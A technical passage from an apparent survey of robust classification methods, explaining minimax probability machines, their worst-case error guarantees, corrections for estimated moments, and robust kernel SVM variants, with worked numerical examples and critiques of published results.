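Both classes can reach an error rate of 20%. Let class +1 take the value 1 with probability 20% and 3.5 with probability 80%. Its mean is 0.2 + 2.8 = 3, and its variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, as required. Let class −1 take the value 1 with probability 20% and −4 with probability 80%, which gives a mean of −3 and a variance of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 = 4. The 20% of each class at x = 1 lies exactly on the boundary, and an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can move that 20% across.

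This pair of distributions also shows that no other fixed rule has a better guarantee. Inputs at x = 1 come from both classes, so any fixed rule must assign that value to one class and misclassify 20% of the other. The same argument works with more features, so a curved boundary cannot improve on the MPM's worst case unless we know more than the class means and covariances, such as the moments of transformed features that the kernel version uses.

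### Ellipsoids that touch

The lowest score in the ellipsoid with centre x̄₊, shape Σ₊ and multiplier γ is w·x̄₊ + b − γs₊, by the formula for the worst point of an ellipsoid. The MPM's constraints therefore require the boundary to separate two ellipsoids, one around each class mean, with the same multiplier γ. Both ellipsoids grow with γ, which can increase until they touch. The boundary is then their common tangent. In the example, the ellipsoids are the intervals from 1 to 5 and from −7 to 1, which meet at the threshold.

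Lanckriet and colleagues describe the geometry using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a point is from a class mean. The two classes' ellipsoids touch at the point that minimizes the larger of its distances to the two means. In El Ghaoui's example, the ellipsoids of two classes in the plane touch at γ = 2.87, which corresponds to an error bound of 10.8%.

The MPM has one ellipsoid per class, instead of a growing sphere around every record as in El Ghaoui's interpretation of the SVM. Individual records affect the MPM's boundary only through the class means and covariances.

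### Normal classes have the same boundary

If both classes are normal, the multiplier is γ = Φ⁻¹(α) instead of √(α/(1 − α)). It still increases with α, so maximizing γ gives the same w and b, and only the accuracy calculated from γ changes. In the example, γ = 2 gives an error of 2.3% instead of 20%.

*Optimally Training a Cascade Classifier* (2010) restates the MPM constraint for several families of distributions, from arbitrary to normal. Between these extremes, if the score is distributed symmetrically about its mean, the error bound is half the two-sided Chebyshev bound, 1/(2γ²), or 12.5% for γ = 2. If the distribution also has a single peak, Gauss's inequality lowers the bound to 2/(9γ²), or 5.6%. The decision boundary is the same in every case, so a user can train an MPM before deciding how much to assume about the classes when quoting an error rate.

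The MPM boundary also equalizes the error rates of two normal classes, which weakens the possible objection that the MPM distorts the boundary to guard against implausible two-point distributions. The worst case does make the guarantee pessimistic. The boundary would be a poor choice mainly when means and covariances do not capture the shape of the classes, such as when one class contains two separate clusters.

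### The guarantee compared with test accuracy

In the 2001 paper, Lanckriet and colleagues tested the MPM on five data sets. They split each at random into 90% training and 10% test data and averaged the results over 50 such splits. The last three columns of the table are for classifiers with a Gaussian kernel, which allows a curved boundary.

| Data set | α, linear MPM | Test accuracy, linear MPM | Test accuracy, linear SVM | α, kernel MPM | Test accuracy, kernel MPM | Test accuracy, kernel SVM |
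|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% | 83.6% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 33.0% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 86.7% |

The MPM is about as accurate as the SVM. The linear MPM was more accurate on three data sets and less accurate on two. Its largest lead was 4.6 percentage points, on the breast cancer data, but the paper does not report how the SVM's constant C was chosen, and a poor choice could account for much of that lead.

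Test accuracy exceeded α in every case, often by a wide margin. On the Pima data, the linear MPM guarantees an accuracy of 31.2%, so its bound on the error rate is 68.8%, while the actual error was 26.2%. A coin toss has an error rate of 50% in each class, so this bound is uninformative, even though the boundary is useful. The bound exceeds 50% whenever γ is below 1, which happens when the distance between the two classes' mean scores is less than the sum of the scores' standard deviations.

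Twonorm is an artificial problem with two normal classes in 20 dimensions. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The class means are 4 apart, so the true γ is 2. The best possible guarantee is 80% and the best possible accuracy is 97.7%, as in the one-feature example. The estimated α of 80.2% is slightly too high, which can happen when the moments are estimated from data.

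We can also convert each linear α back to γ and calculate the accuracy we would expect if the classes were normally distributed. This gives 97.8% for Twonorm, 99.0% for breast cancer and 75.0% for Pima, all within two percentage points of the test accuracy and much closer to it than the worst-case bound. For Ionosphere it gives 90.5%, about five points too high, and for Sonar 90.1%, fifteen points too high. The worst-case guarantee of 62.4% for Sonar still held.

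### When the moments are estimates

Non-normal classes may explain part of the Sonar discrepancy, but estimation error is probably important too. The data set has only 208 records with 60 features, so each covariance matrix has 1,830 distinct entries estimated from fewer than a hundred training records on average. The MPM favors directions in which the classes appear to vary little, so it tends to select one in which the sample happens to vary less than the class does.

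The extreme case occurs when there are more features than records. With N records in total, the differences between records of the same class span at most N − 2 directions. If n is larger than N − 2, some w is perpendicular to all of them. Every record in a class then has the same score, so both standard deviations are zero. Unless the two classes have the same score, γ is infinite and α is 100%. A gene-expression data set with 40 tissue samples and thousands of genes would almost always produce a guarantee of perfect accuracy, even if the class labels were random.

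Strohmann, Belitski and colleagues say the MPM assumes only that the means and covariance matrices are estimated well. This is a demanding assumption. The guarantee applies to every distribution with the stated means and covariances, but those of the true class distribution are usually slightly different.

In 2002, Lanckriet and colleagues added a correction for this. Suppose the true mean is within p standard deviations of its estimate in every direction, and the true covariance matrix differs from its estimate Σ by a matrix of norm at most ρ. The variance of the score is then at most wᵀΣw + ρ‖w‖², which equals wᵀ(Σ + ρI)w, where I is the identity matrix. An error in the mean can lower the mean score by up to p standard deviations. To guarantee accuracy α for all these moments, the constraint for class +1 has to be

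w·x̄₊ + b ≥ (γ + p)√(wᵀ(Σ₊ + ρI)w),

and similarly for class −1. This is the original problem with γ + p in place of γ and an enlarged covariance matrix. One can therefore train an ordinary MPM on Σ₊ + ρI and Σ₋ + ρI, with a different ρ for each class if necessary, and subtract p from the resulting multiplier γ. The error bound becomes

1 − α = 1/(1 + max(0, γ − p)²).

El Ghaoui notes that uncertainty in the covariances changes the boundary by adding a penalty on ‖w‖, while uncertainty in the means lowers the guarantee without changing the boundary.

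In the one-feature example, take p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.44. The standard deviations increase from 1 and 2 to 1.2 and 2.11, so γ = 6/3.31 = 1.81. The threshold moves from 1 to 0.82, and subtracting p from γ raises the error bound from 20% to 27.7%. With one feature and 100 records per class, a p of about 0.2 is reasonable because it is twice the standard error of the mean.

With many features, p has to be much larger. The average squared Mahalanobis distance between a sample mean and the true mean is n/N for a class with N records. For Sonar this is about 0.64, so p should be at least about 0.8. Subtracting this p from γ = 1.29 reduces the guarantee from 62.4% to about 19%, before any allowance for errors in the covariances. Allowing for an error of this size in every direction is cautious, because only the error along w affects the score. But w depends on the same data, so one cannot simply use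 the much smaller error for a direction chosen in advance.

The correction leaves the choice of p and ρ to the user. Cousins and Shawe-Taylor (2017), in *High-Probability Minimax Probability Machines*, derive the allowance from high-probability bounds on how far sample moments can differ from the true ones. They guarantee that, with high probability over the training sample, the worst-case error rate on new inputs is below the stated figure. Each class gets a penalty proportional to the uncertainty in its own moments, so of two equally variable classes, the one with fewer records should receive the larger penalty. Their experiments suggest that this can improve predictions when data are limited.

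When one class has far more records than the other, *K-hyperplane Hinge-Minimax Classifier* uses the worst-case bound for the large class and the SVM's sum of slacks for the small class, where the worst-case bound is loose.

Sampling error is less of a problem if one can generate as many records as needed. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) presents a method for advising people how to change an unfavourable decision made by a complicated classifier. The method approximates that classifier near a person's data with a linear one related to the MPM. Since the complicated classifier can label any number of synthetic inputs, the method can estimate the class moments very accurately.

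Minimax risk classifiers, a more recent family of methods, account for estimation error from the start. As *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* (2025) explains, they minimize the worst-case error over all joint distributions of inputs and labels for which the averages of chosen functions lie within set tolerances of their sample values, with one tolerance for each average. The error bound is valid if the true distribution satisfies these conditions, so it depends on the tolerances just as the corrected MPM's bound depends on p and ρ.

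### Different guarantees for the two classes

The MPM gives both classes the same guarantee, which does not generally minimize the total error. *The Minimum Error Minimax Probability Machine* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2004) replaces α with separate guarantees α₊ and α₋ and maximizes θα₊ + (1 − θ)α₋, where θ is the proportion of inputs that belong to class +1. The two classes' ellipsoids can then have different multipliers when they touch.

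In the one-feature example with equally common classes, the best threshold under this criterion is 0.57, compared with 1 for the MPM. The error bounds are 14.5% for class +1 and 23.9% for class −1, which average 19.2% instead of 20%. The gain is small because the MPM's threshold was already close to the best one.

The training problem is harder, however. If α₋ is fixed, and γ₋ is its multiplier, the largest multiplier for class +1 is the maximum of

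(1 − γ₋s₋)/s₊ subject to w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋) = 1.

Every local maximum of this ratio is global. Huang and colleagues solve this problem for one value of α₋, update it by fitting a parabola to earlier results, and repeat. The outer search can stop at a local optimum, although they found the objective was often concave in practice.

Holding α₋ fixed gives a biased version, for cases in which one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose class +1 is infected patients, class −1 is healthy patients, and a guarantee of 50% is acceptable for the healthy ones. Then γ₋ = 1, so the threshold is one standard deviation above the healthy mean, at −1. This threshold is four standard deviations below the infected mean, so the guarantee for infected patients is 16/17, or 94.1%. A standard SVM can also favour one class by penalizing its slacks more heavily, but the user has to find by trial and error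 which penalty produces the desired accuracy.

The minimum-error boundary depends on whether we assume normality, but the MPM's boundary does not. Huang and colleagues generated two normal classes whose means differed in one feature, where they were 3 and −1, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The MPM's threshold was 0.333, where both classes have an error rate of 9.1%. The minimum-error threshold was 0.660, where the two density curves cross, and it reduces the average error to 8.5%. This threshold uses the normal multiplier. The distribution-free multiplier would put it at about 0.73, with almost the same average error.

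Huang and colleagues argue that the normal multiplier also suits data with many features, because a weighted sum of many independent features is close to normal unless a few of them dominate. In *Bayes-optimal minimax probability machines*, Maldonado, López and colleagues later adapted two MPM variants to normally distributed classes, reasoning that a worst-case analysis may not be ideal for nearly normal data.

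On six benchmark data sets, the minimum-error version was more accurate than the MPM, and its two guarantees differed substantially on every set except Twonorm, whose classes have the same covariance matrix. Test accuracy was above the bound on all six, so Huang and colleagues did not apply the correction for estimated moments to these data. But this is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because for nearly normal classes the bound is so loose that it would hold even if they were quite inaccurate.

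Minimizing total error can also be the wrong aim when one class is rare. Suppose nine out of ten inputs in the example belong to class +1. The minimum-error threshold is then about −1, and the bound on the overall error is 0.9 × 5.9% + 0.1 × 50% = 10.3%. Always predicting +1 requires no data and has an error of 10%, slightly below the optimized bound.

*A Minimax Probability Machine for Non-Decomposable Performance Measures* (Luo, Qiao and Zhang, 2021) therefore maximizes a guarantee on the F-measure. In its basic form, the F-measure is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of the rare class that the classifier finds) and precision (the share of its rare-class predictions that are correct). Always predicting the common class gives an F-measure of zero. In the example, the threshold at −1 guarantees an F-measure of 0.49 for the rare class. Moving the threshold to about −0.2 raises the guaranteed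 F-measure to 0.54 and the guaranteed recall from 50% to 66%.

### How the MPM is related to the SVM

Between the SVM and the MPM lies a classifier with fixed guarantees and a margin. Maldonado, Carrasco and López (2019), in *Regularized minimax probability machine*, attribute it to Saketha Nath and Bhattacharyya. The user chooses an error tolerance for each class, which fixes the multipliers γ₊ and γ₋, and training solves

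minimize ½‖w‖²

subject to w·x̄₊ + b ≥ 1 + γ₊s₊ and −(w·x̄₋ + b) ≥ 1 + γ₋s₋.

This is an SVM whose training data consist of two ellipsoids. In the one-feature example with a tolerance of 50% for each class, both multipliers are 1, and the ellipsoids are the intervals from 2 to 4 and from −5 to −1. The widest margin is the gap between −1 and 2, so the boundary is at 0.5. If both multipliers equal some γ below 2, the gap is 6 − 3γ wide and the boundary is at γ/2. With γ = 0, the ellipsoids shrink to the class means, and the classifier assigns each input to the nearer mean. As γ approaches 2, the gap closes and the boundary approaches x = 1, the MPM's boundary. For γ above 2, such as the 4.36 that a tolerance of 5% requires, the problem has no solution.

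Takeda, Mitsugi and Kanamori (2012), in *A Unified Robust Classification Model*, extend this connection to several other classifiers. They represent each class by a set, U₊ or U₋, and choose w to

maximize the smallest value of w·(x₊ − x₋) over x₊ in U₊ and x₋ in U₋, subject to ‖w‖ = 1.

When the sets do not intersect, the maximum is the shortest distance between them, and the boundary bisects the shortest segment joining them. If each set is the convex hull of a class's training records, this is the SVM without slack. For classes that overlap, Takeda and colleagues use reduced convex hulls, which limit the weight of any one record in a weighted average. These correspond to the ν-SVM, a version of the soft-margin SVM in which a parameter ν replaces C. Ellipsoids around the class means lead to the MPM.

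| Sets | Sets apart | Sets touching | Sets overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced convex hulls of the records | ν-SVM | Smallest ν for which the ν-SVM gives a useful solution | Extended ν-SVM |
| Ellipsoids around the two means | Margin classifier with fixed tolerances | MPM | New in 2012 |
| One ellipsoid around the difference of the means, with shape Σ₊ + Σ₋ | Margin version of Fisher's method | Fisher's discriminant analysis | New in 2012 |

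The MPM and the SVM therefore solve the same kind of robust problem with different uncertainty sets. The MPM enlarges its ellipsoids until no margin remains, whereas the SVM keeps its sets fixed and maximizes the distance between them.

The last column allows guarantees that the convex methods cannot meet. When the sets overlap, requiring ‖w‖ = 1 rules out w = 0 but makes the problem non-convex. Takeda and colleagues replace this requirement with a linear constraint at the current w, solve the resulting convex problem, rescale the solution to length 1, and repeat. The algorithm always stops but may return only a local optimum. They prove results about the model and the algorithm but do not test the new classifiers on data, so they do not show whether the added range is useful.

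Maldonado and colleagues combine the two aims in another way, by minimizing

½‖w‖² + C₁η₁ + C₂η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are the worst-case error rates of the two classes. Each class mean also has to have a score of at least 1 on its own side. The constants C₁ and C₂ decide how much margin to give up for a better guarantee. The penalty on ‖w‖ stabilizes the solution when the covariance matrices are poorly estimated, much as adding ρI does. This problem is not convex either. They report better predictions than with the unpenalized versions in tests on sixteen benchmark data sets.

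Takeda and colleagues caution that "robust" here refers to robust optimization, not to resistance to outliers. The MPM can be more sensitive to outliers than the SVM. Suppose class +1 in the one-feature example has 100 records, and a typing error changes one of them from 3.0 to 30. The class mean rises to 3.27 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.9. The MPM's threshold then moves from 1 to −0.42, and if class −1 is normally distributed, the error rate for that class rises from 2.3% to 9.9%. The typing error doesn't affect an SVM, because the faulty record is far on the correct side of the boundary and has no slack.

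Huang, Yang and colleagues describe this difference as one between local and global learning in *Maxi-Min Margin Machine*. The SVM's boundary depends on the records near it, while the MPM's depends on the overall spread of each class. The paper proposes a large-margin classifier that uses both kinds of information.

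## Nonlinear classifiers

For some classes, no hyperplane is a good boundary. Suppose class +1 has a record at 0 on a single feature and class −1 has records at −2 and 2. No threshold separates the classes, but if x² is added as a second feature, the records become (0, 0), (−2, 4) and (2, 4), and the line x² = 2 separates them. The function that turns the input x into (x, x²) is called a feature map, φ, and its outputs lie in a feature space. A hyperplane in the feature space corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space.

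The feature space can be very large. With 34 features there are already 595 products of two features, counting squares. A kernel avoids computing them because it is a function k(x, x′) that gives the dot product φ(x)·φ(x′) directly. For products of two features it is (x·x′)², a polynomial kernel of degree 2. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²) with width σ, corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions. The trained weight vector is a weighted sum of the mapped training records, w = Σⱼ aⱼφ(xⱼ), so the score of an input is

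f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼk(xⱼ, x) + b.

Training then needs only the N × N matrix K of kernel values between the N training records.

### Where the linear derivation breaks

The robust constraint for record i is still yᵢf(x) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every x in the ball of radius r around xᵢ. For a linear score, the dual norm gives the worst case. With a Gaussian kernel, the score is a sum of positive and negative Gaussians centred on the training records, so yᵢf(x) can have several local minima inside the ball, and no formula gives the lowest.

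The score is linear in φ(x), but φ does not map a ball of inputs to a ball in feature space. For example, the map from x to (x, x²) turns the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 into an arc of a parabola. With a Gaussian kernel, every φ(x) has length 1 because k(x, x) = 1, so a ball of inputs becomes a curved patch on a sphere.

### Enclosing the image in a ball

One solution is to find a ball in feature space that contains the whole image, and then apply the linear derivation to that ball. The kernel gives its radius, since the squared distance between two mapped points is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). For the Gaussian kernel and an input shift of at most r, the radius is

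R = √(2 − 2exp(−r²/2σ²)).

With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, R is 0.485. However large the shift, R stays below √2.

In *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, Maggioni and Spinelli (2023) derive such radii for Gaussian and polynomial kernels. For a polynomial kernel (x·x′)ᵈ, the radius simplifies to (‖x‖ + r)ᵈ − ‖x‖ᵈ. With d = 2 and r = 0.5, the radius is 1.25 for a record of length 1 and 3.25 for a record of length 3. The same measurement error therefore requires a larger ball for records farther from the origin, so centring the data changes the radii.

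For a box of half-width r, Maggioni and Spinelli replace r with r√n, the distance to a corner. With 34 features, a half-width of 0.5 and σ = 1, R is 1.404 and its maximum is 1.414, so with a Gaussian kernel this narrow, R is almost as large as it would be if nothing were known about the record.

The exact robust constraint for the enclosing ball is

yᵢf(xᵢ) − R‖w‖ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, with ‖w‖ = √(aᵀKa),

and the training problem is again an SOCP. Maggioni and Spinelli use a larger allowance. By the triangle inequality, ‖w‖ is at most the sum of |aⱼ|√Kⱼⱼ, and their constraint is

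yᵢf(xᵢ) − R Σⱼ |aⱼ|√Kⱼⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

This penalizes the coefficients directly, and training becomes a linear program if the objective also uses Σ|aⱼ|. The paper calls the result equivalent to the original robust problem, but its proof only bounds the worst case. Both constraints are safe, meaning that if a record's slack is below 1, the classifier correctly classifies every input within r of that record. But they can reject classifiers that meet the original requirement.

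For example, suppose the data have one feature, σ = 1, and the classifier is f(x) = 2k(0, x) − 2k(2, x). A sample of class +1 recorded at 0 has a score of 1.73, and its true value lies within 0.5 of the recorded value.

| Points considered | Drop in score | Worst score | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual inputs, −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Points of the ball that have length 1 | 1.14 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
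| Whole ball, using ‖w‖ | 1.27 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Whole ball, using Σ\|aⱼ\|√Kⱼⱼ | 1.94 | −0.21 | 1.21 |

The true worst case needs no slack, but with the last constraint the sample appears to be at risk of misclassification, because the ball contains points that no input produces. Some of these points are not on the unit sphere, but removing them helps only a little (second row). Most of the excess arises because the inputs move along a single curve, while the ball extends in every direction of the feature space, including the one that lowers the score fastest.

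### Results of the 2023 model

Maggioni and Spinelli's method first solves the training problem above. It then keeps the coefficients and searches for the threshold that gives the fewest training errors, counting a record as an error if its worst-case score is on the wrong side of the threshold. They tested the method on 12 public data sets, randomly splitting each one 96 times into 75% training and 25% test data. The table gives average test errors for six of the sets.

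| Data set | Kernel | No uncertainty | ℓ1 ball | ℓ2 ball | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | Gaussian | 20.47% | 19.12% | 19.30% | 19.61% |
| Biodegradation | Gaussian | 12.88% | 11.78% | 12.72% | 12.86% |
| Heart disease | Linear | 17.48% | 16.84% | 17.53% | 16.36% |
| Dermatology | Quadratic | 1.64% | 1.65% | 1.57% | 0.55% |
| Breast cancer diagnostic | Quadratic | 3.02% | 2.63% | 2.65% | 2.39% |
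| Mammographic mass | Quadratic | 15.71% | 15.49% | 15.42% | 15.54% |

The robust versions had a lower error in 33 of 36 comparisons across the 12 data sets, and the box version was the best on six data sets. Maggioni and Spinelli conclude that a more conservative model of the uncertainty helps.

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 ball columns report results for the same training problem whenever r is the same, because the formulas then give both balls the same feature-space radius. Yet the reported errors differ by 0.94 percentage points on the biodegradation data, where the best improvement over the ordinary classifier is 1.10 points. Something other than the shape of the uncertainty set, such as the random splits, must explain that difference, and it could also explain much of the improvement.

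The Gaussian results also have little to do with the uncertainty of individual records. Maggioni and Spinelli give all records of a class the same r, so a two-class problem with a Gaussian kernel has only two values of R. The threshold b can absorb the difference between them, so the argument for equal balls applies. Up to a common factor, the first step returns the same coefficients as the ordinary version with a different penalty on slack. R varies from record to record only with the quadratic and cubic kernels.

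On the breast cancer diagnostic data, the robust classifier labelled every malignant tumour benign once r exceeded a thousandth of the largest standard deviation of any feature in the class. Errors that small could hardly make real tumours indistinguishable, so the classifier probably allowed for far too much error. Maggioni and Spinelli recommend low uncertainty levels for this problem because missing a malignant tumour is worse than labelling a benign one malignant.

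They also compared their nonlinear model with two linear robust methods on eight data sets. It ranked significantly better than one of them, but not significantly better than the method of Faccini and colleagues (p = 0.45). Robustness adds almost no computing time. With 1,055 records, the ordinary version took 485 seconds and the robust versions took 492 to 498. The kernel takes up most of the time, since the time rises between the square and the cube of the number of records. The smallest data set, with 68 records, took 0.3 seconds.

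### Explicit features for large data sets

An SOCP with one cone per record is even harder to scale. Couellan and Jan (2017), in *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers*, estimate that an interior-point method needs N³ operations per iteration and a number of iterations proportional to √N, so doubling the data multiplies the time by about 11. They replace the kernel with a short list of explicit features, which makes training a linear problem again. A stochastic gradient method can then solve it using one random record at a time, and the amount of computation per step does not depend on N.

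Their first scheme uses random Fourier features. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, one draws M random vectors ωⱼ, whose entries are normal with mean 0 and variance 1/σ², and represents an input by the 2M numbers cos(ωⱼ·x)/√M and sin(ωⱼ·x)/√M. The dot product of two such lists approximates the kernel. Each cosine and sine pair is a point on a circle, and an input error Δ turns it through the angle ωⱼ·Δ. For a Euclidean ball this angle is at most θⱼ = r‖ωⱼ‖, so the whole list moves by no more than

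R = √(average over j of min(4, θⱼ²)).

The published formula has only the constant factor under the root, which can make R too small.

The guarantee covers the original inputs, even though the random features only approximate the kernel, because the classifier uses these same features. With one input variable, r = 0.5 and σ = 1, R is about 0.50, close to the 0.485 of the exact kernel. But the bound loosens as input variables are added, because it allows the input error to take the worst direction for every ωⱼ at once. With 34 input variables and the same r and σ, a typical θⱼ² is 8.5, so nearly every term reaches its limit of 4. R is then about 2, the greatest distance between any two points on the unit sphere, so the bound gives no information.

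A wider kernel makes the angles smaller. Couellan and Jan show that, for a Euclidean ball, the angles stay below θ with high probability if σ is at least 3r√n/θ. With 34 features, r = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, this condition requires σ to be at least 17.5. A kernel that wide may be too smooth to separate the classes, and they suggest taking the condition into account when choosing σ by cross-validation.

Their second scheme, the Nyström method, builds the features from the kernel values between an input and m chosen training records. They bound how much an input error can change each of these values. The last step of the derivation multiplies the squared bound by the number of features. This factor is unnecessary because the step only projects a vector onto perpendicular unit vectors, which cannot lengthen it. With 100 features, the published radius is ten times as large as necessary. The paper contains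 no experiments, so it is unclear how either scheme performs on real data.

### Treating the kernel values as uncertain

Shivaswamy and colleagues take a different route for records with missing values. The dual of their linear problem contains dot products between unknown points in different ellipsoids, and a kernel cannot be evaluated at unknown points. They therefore describe each record by its list of kernel values with all N training records, k(x) = (k(x₁, x), …, k(x_N, x)). The score a·k(x) + b is linear in this list. If the list has mean k(xᵢ) and covariance matrix Sᵢ, the earlier derivation gives

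yᵢ(a·k(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γ√(aᵀSᵢa),

with the same distribution-free γ. The training problem is an SOCP with N coefficients and a limit on ‖a‖.

The difficulty is finding Sᵢ. Shivaswamy and colleagues suggest either a spherical covariance, which gives every kernel value the same variance and no correlation, or the sample covariance of the lists for the record's nearest neighbours. They tested the spherical version on simulated data with five features, where class +1 filled a ball and class −1 filled a shell around it. Linear classifiers failed because one class surrounded the other. The robust kernel classifier had the lowest error, ahead of a kernel SVM trained on imputed values, but each of the ten test sets had only 20 points.

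With either covariance, a tolerance of 5% applies to an assumed distribution of kernel values and gives no guarantee for a stated input error. If the error in a measurement doubles, neither covariance has to change. Kernel values also vary by different amounts, which a spherical covariance cannot represent. With σ = 1, moving an input by 0.5 can change its kernel value with a record at distance 1 from 0.61 to 0.32, but its value with a record at distance 5 stays below 0.0001. A covariance from five neighbours has variance in at most four directions, so the constraint ignores errors in all the others.

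The constraint also uses the wrong mean. Suppose the sample recorded at 0 in the earlier example has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its kernel value with a training record at 0 is 1 without error and less than 1 otherwise, with a mean of 0.89. The mean score is 1.43, but the constraint uses the score at the recorded input, 1.73. A user who knows the error distribution could draw many versions of the record, compute the kernel values for each, and use their mean and covariance. The constraint would then reflect the stated input error, apart from sampling error in these moments.

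### Treating the kernel matrix as uncertain

Sometimes the data are available only through the kernel. In *Efficient Methods for Robust Classification Under Uncertainty in Kernel Matrices*, Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues (2012) classify proteins by their three-dimensional structure. X-ray crystallography locates the atoms to within a known resolution, and a program aligns two structures and computes a kernel value from the alignment. For one pair of proteins, with resolutions of 1.8 and 2.0 ångströms, the kernel value was 1.36. When Ben-Tal and colleagues moved the atoms at random within these limits, it ranged from 1.15 to 1.50.

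The earlier paper *Robust Formulations for Handling Uncertainty in Kernel Matrices* (Bhadra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2010) added independent noise to every entry of K and imposed a chance constraint. Ben-Tal and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote it, criticize this approach on three grounds. The training problem is generally not convex. The errors are not independent, because one badly measured protein affects every kernel value in its row. The noisy matrix also may not be a kernel matrix. For example, if two records have K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 1 and K₁₂ = 0.9, an error of 0.2 can raise K₁₂ to 1.1, and the squared distance between their images would be 2 − 2.2 = −0.2.

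Independence is more plausible when a quantum computer estimates each kernel value from a separate set of repeated measurements. *Shot-frugal and Robust quantum kernel classifiers* (2022), co-authored by Bhattacharyya, argues that classifying reliably takes far fewer measurements than estimating kernel values precisely.

The 2012 method allows only valid kernel matrices. It draws one possible version of every record from its uncertainty set, computes the kernel matrix of these versions, and repeats this L times. The uncertain matrix is then

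K = K̄ + h₁K₁ + … + h_LK_L, with every hₗ ≥ 0 and ‖h‖ ≤ κ,

where K̄ is the matrix for the recorded data and κ sets the amount of uncertainty. Ben-Tal and colleagues apply this to the SVM's dual problem, which chooses multipliers λᵢ between 0 and C, with Σλᵢyᵢ = 0, to maximize

Σλᵢ − ½ Σᵢⱼ λᵢλⱼyᵢyⱼKᵢⱼ.

They maximize the smallest value this can take over the set. Let vₗ be the double sum with Kₗ in place of K, so vₗ is never negative. If the norm on h is Euclidean, the uncertain part of the double sum is at most κ‖v‖, and the problem is an SOCP.

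The set only approximates the effects of the input errors. For the pair of proteins, every sampled kernel value is positive, so the recorded 1.36 can increase in the model but never fall to 1.15. Up to an overall scale, the matrices in the set are weighted averages of the recorded and sampled ones.

A more serious problem with the guarantee is that maximizing the smallest dual value selects the kernel in the set with the lowest training objective, ½‖w‖² + CΣξᵢ. This follows from the minimax theorem, because the maximum of the dual equals the minimum of the training objective for each kernel. Suppose the images of two records of opposite classes are a squared distance of 1 apart under K̄ and 0.8 apart under a single sampled matrix. Without slack, the objective is 2 divided by the squared distance. With κ = 1, the "worst" matrix raises the squared distance to 1.8 and lowers the objective from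 2 to 1.11. This is a favourable choice, like Bi and Zhang's, and has the same form as multiple kernel learning, which chooses the best combination of several kernels. It gives a lower bound on the training objective for all kernels in the set, but does not ensure that any record keeps its margin when its kernel values change.

Ben-Tal and colleagues nevertheless report that their classifiers achieved the desired robustness on synthetic data and protein structures. This may be because training on a mixture of sampled kernels averages out some of the error. For large problems, they replace the interior-point solver with a gradient method for the combined problem in λ and h, which they found considerably faster. The gradient method's error falls in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations.

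### The kernel minimax probability machine

The MPM needs only the mean and standard deviation of the score in each class, and the kernel provides both. Substitute w = Σⱼ aⱼφ(xⱼ), as Lanckriet and colleagues do. A part of w perpendicular to all the mapped records would change neither the objective nor the constraint, so nothing is lost. Let K₊ contain the rows of K for the N₊ records of class +1, and let k̄₊ be the average of these rows. The mean score of the class is a·k̄₊ + b. Subtracting k̄₊ from every row gives a centred matrix K̃₊, and the standard deviation of the score is ‖K̃₊a‖/√N₊. With the same definitions for class −1, the training problem is

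minimize ‖K̃₊a‖/√N₊ + ‖K̃₋a‖/√N₋ subject to a·(k̄₊ − k̄₋) = 1.

As before, γ is 1 divided by the minimum, and the guaranteed accuracy is γ²/(1 + γ²). The problem is an SOCP of the same form as the linear one, but with N variables instead of n. Solving it takes time proportional to N³, so the number of records matters far more than it did for the linear MPM.

If the feature-space means and covariances are correct, the guarantee covers new inputs from each class. But a Gaussian kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, and N records cannot determine a covariance matrix there. If all the records are different, the Gaussian kernel matrix is invertible, so some choice of a gives every record of class +1 a score of ½ and every record of class −1 a score of −½. Both standard deviations are then zero, and the guaranteed accuracy is 100% however the records are labelled. The linear MPM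 has this problem only when there are too many features for the number of records.

However, Lanckriet and colleagues report guarantees below 100% for Gaussian kernels. Rounding error or a regularization step that the paper does not mention could explain this. They list the effect of estimated means and covariances as a question for later work.

Adding ρI to each covariance matrix, as in the linear correction, prevents the standard deviations from vanishing. Each variance becomes ‖K̃a‖²/N_c + ρaᵀKa, where N_c is the number of records in the class. The guarantee may then depend mostly on ρ. For example, a kernel can be so narrow that its value is almost zero for any two different records, meaning that it shows no similarity between them. With 100 records per class, the solution then has γ² = 1/(200ρ), and the guaranteed accuracy is 98% for ρ = 0.0001, 83% for ρ = 0.001 and 5% for ρ = 0.1.

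The last value is the best justified. Since the mapped records have length 1, the error in a covariance matrix estimated from N_c of them is typically around 1/√N_c or less, however many dimensions the space has. For 100 records, 1/√N_c is 0.1. The allowance for errors in the mean needs a similar change, because the earlier estimate of its size, √(n/N), is infinite in this space.

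## Choosing the size of the uncertainty and measuring the result

Every method described so far takes the size of the uncertainty, r or γ, as given. A user has to get it from an instrument's known error, a stated tolerance or a search for the best accuracy, and each source supports a different claim about the trained classifier.

### Where r and γ come from

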